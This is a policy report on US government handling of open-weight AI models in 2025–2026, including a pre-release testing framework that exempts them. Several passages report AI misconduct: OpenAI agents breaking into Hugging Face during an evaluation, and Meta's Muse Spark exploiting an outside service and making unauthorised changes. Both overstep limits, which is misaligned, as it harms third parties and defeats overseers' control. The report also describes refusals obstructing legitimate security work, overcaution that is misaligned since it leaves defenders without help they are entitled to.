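President Donald Trump's administration promoted American open-weight models from 2025. In August 2026 it told AI companies that its new programme for testing advanced AI before release would not cover these models. The exclusion reportedly applies however capable a model is, whereas the July 2023 commitments did not cover Llama 2 because it was too weak.

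### The export rule and the AI Action Plan

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export control usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The threshold for needing a licence was 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, as in Biden's 2023 order, but the rule exempted open-weight models of any size. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since guarding their weights would achieve little once a better model was free to download. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

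Two months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, the plan described leading American open models as strategically valuable because they could become global standards. Meta had made the same argument to the Commerce Department in 2024. The administration also said open models lower costs, help academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive information to an outside provider.

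### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, the date in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
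3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This test is narrower than Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also covered other risks. But it measures what a model can do, while Biden's interim threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was based on the amount of computation used in training.

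The order does not mention open or closed weights. Its section on the framework cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. "Publication" would naturally include posting weights online, so the order protects open-weight developers, like closed developers, from compulsory approval under the framework. It also does not prevent open-weight developers from volunteering models for testing.

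The early-access stage suits closed models better. Before publishing a model's weights, an open-weight developer could let the NSA test the model and could share the weights with a few hospitals or banks. But those partners would lose their head start on the day of publication, when attackers could download the same model and remove its safeguards.

### The framework shown to companies on August 4

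The White House presented the finished framework to AI companies on August 4 but did not publish it. The public knows about it through people who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, said that staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI took part in the discussions.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

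Several outlets independently reported the exclusion of open-weight models. Reuters cited two sources, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cited three. Reports differed on whose models were exempt. Ramkumar (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for American companies. Bloomberg's sources said Chinese open-weight models would not be tested either, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times. The two accounts are compatible, since a voluntary programme for American developers would not cover Chinese ones.

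According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models "once they've been released". Read literally, this clause protects only models that are already public, so it would not stop the government from reviewing an open-weight model before its release. The reported definition of a covered model, however, does rule out such a review.

The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, relayed American press reports that exempt models might face review if their capabilities advanced suddenly. Neither report identified a threshold for including them.

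The value of an exemption from a voluntary test is also unclear. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards, so companies with covered models may feel they have little choice but to take part. The exemption could even be a disadvantage for open-weight developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that some developers feared customers would prefer closed models with an apparent government seal of approval. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

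### Capability in 2023, form of release in 2026

The July commitments applied to any sufficiently powerful model, whether or not its developer planned to publish the weights. The table compares these commitments with the 2026 framework as the press described it.

| New model | July 2023 commitments | August 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, stronger than every rival | Covered | Covered if officials find advanced cyber capabilities |
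| Open-weight, stronger than every rival | Covered | Not covered |
| Closed, well behind the leaders | Not covered if the frontier moves | Probably not covered |
| Open-weight, well behind the leaders | Not covered if the frontier moves | Not covered |

Llama 2 would have been outside the scope of both the 2023 terms and the reported 2026 terms. It was not capable enough for the 2023 terms, which would have covered a sufficiently capable successor from Meta. The reported 2026 terms exclude open-weight models however capable they are, and officials would have to change the framework to include them. A developer could also take a covered model out of the programme by deciding to publish its weights.

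This reverses the usual reasoning about irreversible decisions, since a test before release is worth more for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

The exclusion makes more sense if open-weight models reliably lag behind closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cited an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. That gap would give the government some of the warning time that NTIA had hoped to gain by watching closed models. But NTIA also wanted officials to set thresholds for acting on what they saw, and no press account of the framework describes any. The lag is also shrinking. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* put it at six to ten months in 2025.

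The government can still test open-weight models after release, because it can download them like anyone else. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. According to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Businesses can use such results to decide against a model, but by then attackers can already download it.

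### The case for leaving open-weight models out

Competition with China was a central reason the administration supported open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 per cent. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said on the day of the White House meeting that he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth". A review that applied only to American developers could delay their releases while Chinese companies published freely.

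The delay would be short, however, and the programme was voluntary. Some experts also thought the exemption would help Chinese companies, whose models compete with closed American ones that would face review. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser under Biden, said it could give Chinese companies a "boost", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy answered that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, and that the government was dealing with access to them separately. He was right that a voluntary programme could not constrain Chinese models, but this does not explain why American open-weight models should be exempt.

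Small companies were another reason for caution. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated July 24, argued that start-ups and universities could build on open-weight models without training their own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Andreessen Horowitz. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), though both mostly sell closed models.

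The letter responded to a possible ban on Chinese models rather than to safety testing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that it appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push for such a ban. The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and said openness allowed rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. They did not ask for an exemption from safety tests. Concern for start-ups does not require exempting every open-weight model either, since the government could limit testing to the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train.

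Nvidia had the same commercial interest in 2026 as in 2023, when its executives supported Llama 2. But the 2026 signatories were more candid about the risks than Llama 2's supporters, whose statement had not mentioned misuse. The signatories accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that same month during a cyber evaluation. The Manhattan Institute reported that safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, so the company's staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate security work. A developer could also solve the problem by loosening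 a closed model's restrictions for trusted defenders, as the June order's early-access plan was meant to do.

### The case for testing them

Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, he denied ever having wanted to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend). He proposed exempting weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

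Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Defenders can often patch software within days, so an argument based on cybersecurity does not necessarily apply to biology.

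Amodei also stressed that nobody can withdraw published weights. The signatories had conceded this but argued that prohibition was the wrong response to the risk. Their objection applies to a ban, but Amodei proposed testing models and restricting them only if the results justified it.

The evidence of biological danger was still incomplete. In July 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that within two to three years AI might supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. Three years later he wrote about what sufficiently capable models "may be able to" do, and did not claim in the statement that any existing open-weight model could do it. He treated this uncertainty as a reason to test models before release. The June order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not test any model for biological danger.

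Critics questioned Amodei's motives. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors. Anthropic had the same commercial interest as in 2023. But Amodei's proposal would also apply to Anthropic's models, and he opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, though such a ban would have protected the company more directly.

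Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejected the idea that open-weight models are inherently dangerous and argued that government restrictions posed the greater risk. Amodei's proposal does not depend on that idea, since he would apply the same tests to open and closed models. Enforcement is a harder objection to answer. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work and include even the Chinese government. He thought China might, out of self-interest, agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons. Until it did, American tests would not cover many of the strongest open-weight models.

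The Manhattan Institute proposed a compromise in which AI companies would receive protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal shows that supporters of open weights can also favour testing. However, the institute admitted that the range of models strong enough to compete with China's and safe enough to publish might be narrow.

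### Meta after Llama

Meta signed the July letter, but by then it no longer relied on Llama alone. In April 2026 it had introduced Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, but it does not appear to have published the weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Hedlin cited as an example of a model small enough to run on a personal device.

In 2023 Meta published the strongest version of Llama 2. With Muse, it seems to decide model by model whether to release the weights, which is consistent with its October 2023 statement that not every model suits an open licence. As a result, the two exclusions now affect different Meta products. Muse Glimmer is outside the 2026 framework because its weights are public. Muse Spark could be covered if officials considered it state of the art, but people familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that Meta might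 not have to submit its models.

Muse Spark's cyber abilities were large enough to matter. Nolan cited a report by The Information that version 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. A contractor had misconfigured the test, accidentally giving the model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and made unauthorised changes. Because Muse Spark was closed, Meta could still restrict or correct it.

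### Bills in Congress

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would treat open-weight models differently than the White House framework does. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the bill's main duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before each release. By this account, the duties depend on the company's size and the model's power, so publishing the weights would not exempt a company like Meta.

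The draft would also direct Congress's auditors to examine how well companies protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Outside researchers could not verify such protection under the July 2023 commitments. Trahan also co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led framework.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill as a response to the attack, which involved closed models. The government could not enforce a shutdown order on every private copy of an open-weight model.

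Another bill would promote American open-weight models. Its sponsor is Rep. Gabe Evans, a Republican, whose office calls it the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* dates its introduction to August 27. The bill would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models, publish comparisons of their cost, performance and adoption with those of models from foreign adversaries, and warn the public about the foreign models' risks. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the bill by early September, but it still needed votes in the full House and the Senate.

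### The White House position in November

On November 24, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. The Straits Times published the statement in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a day after Nvidia's board announced it would reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. People familiar with the matter said President Trump and Vice President J.D. Vance had intervened for him, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that connection. Reuters described the August exemption as a win for supporters of open weights and did not report any change to it.

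Support for open weights did not extend to Chinese models. Reuters reported that the administration was considering a requirement for American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. They also asked the government to give American open-weight developers more access to computing power. Neither proposal would require an American company to test a model before publishing its weights.
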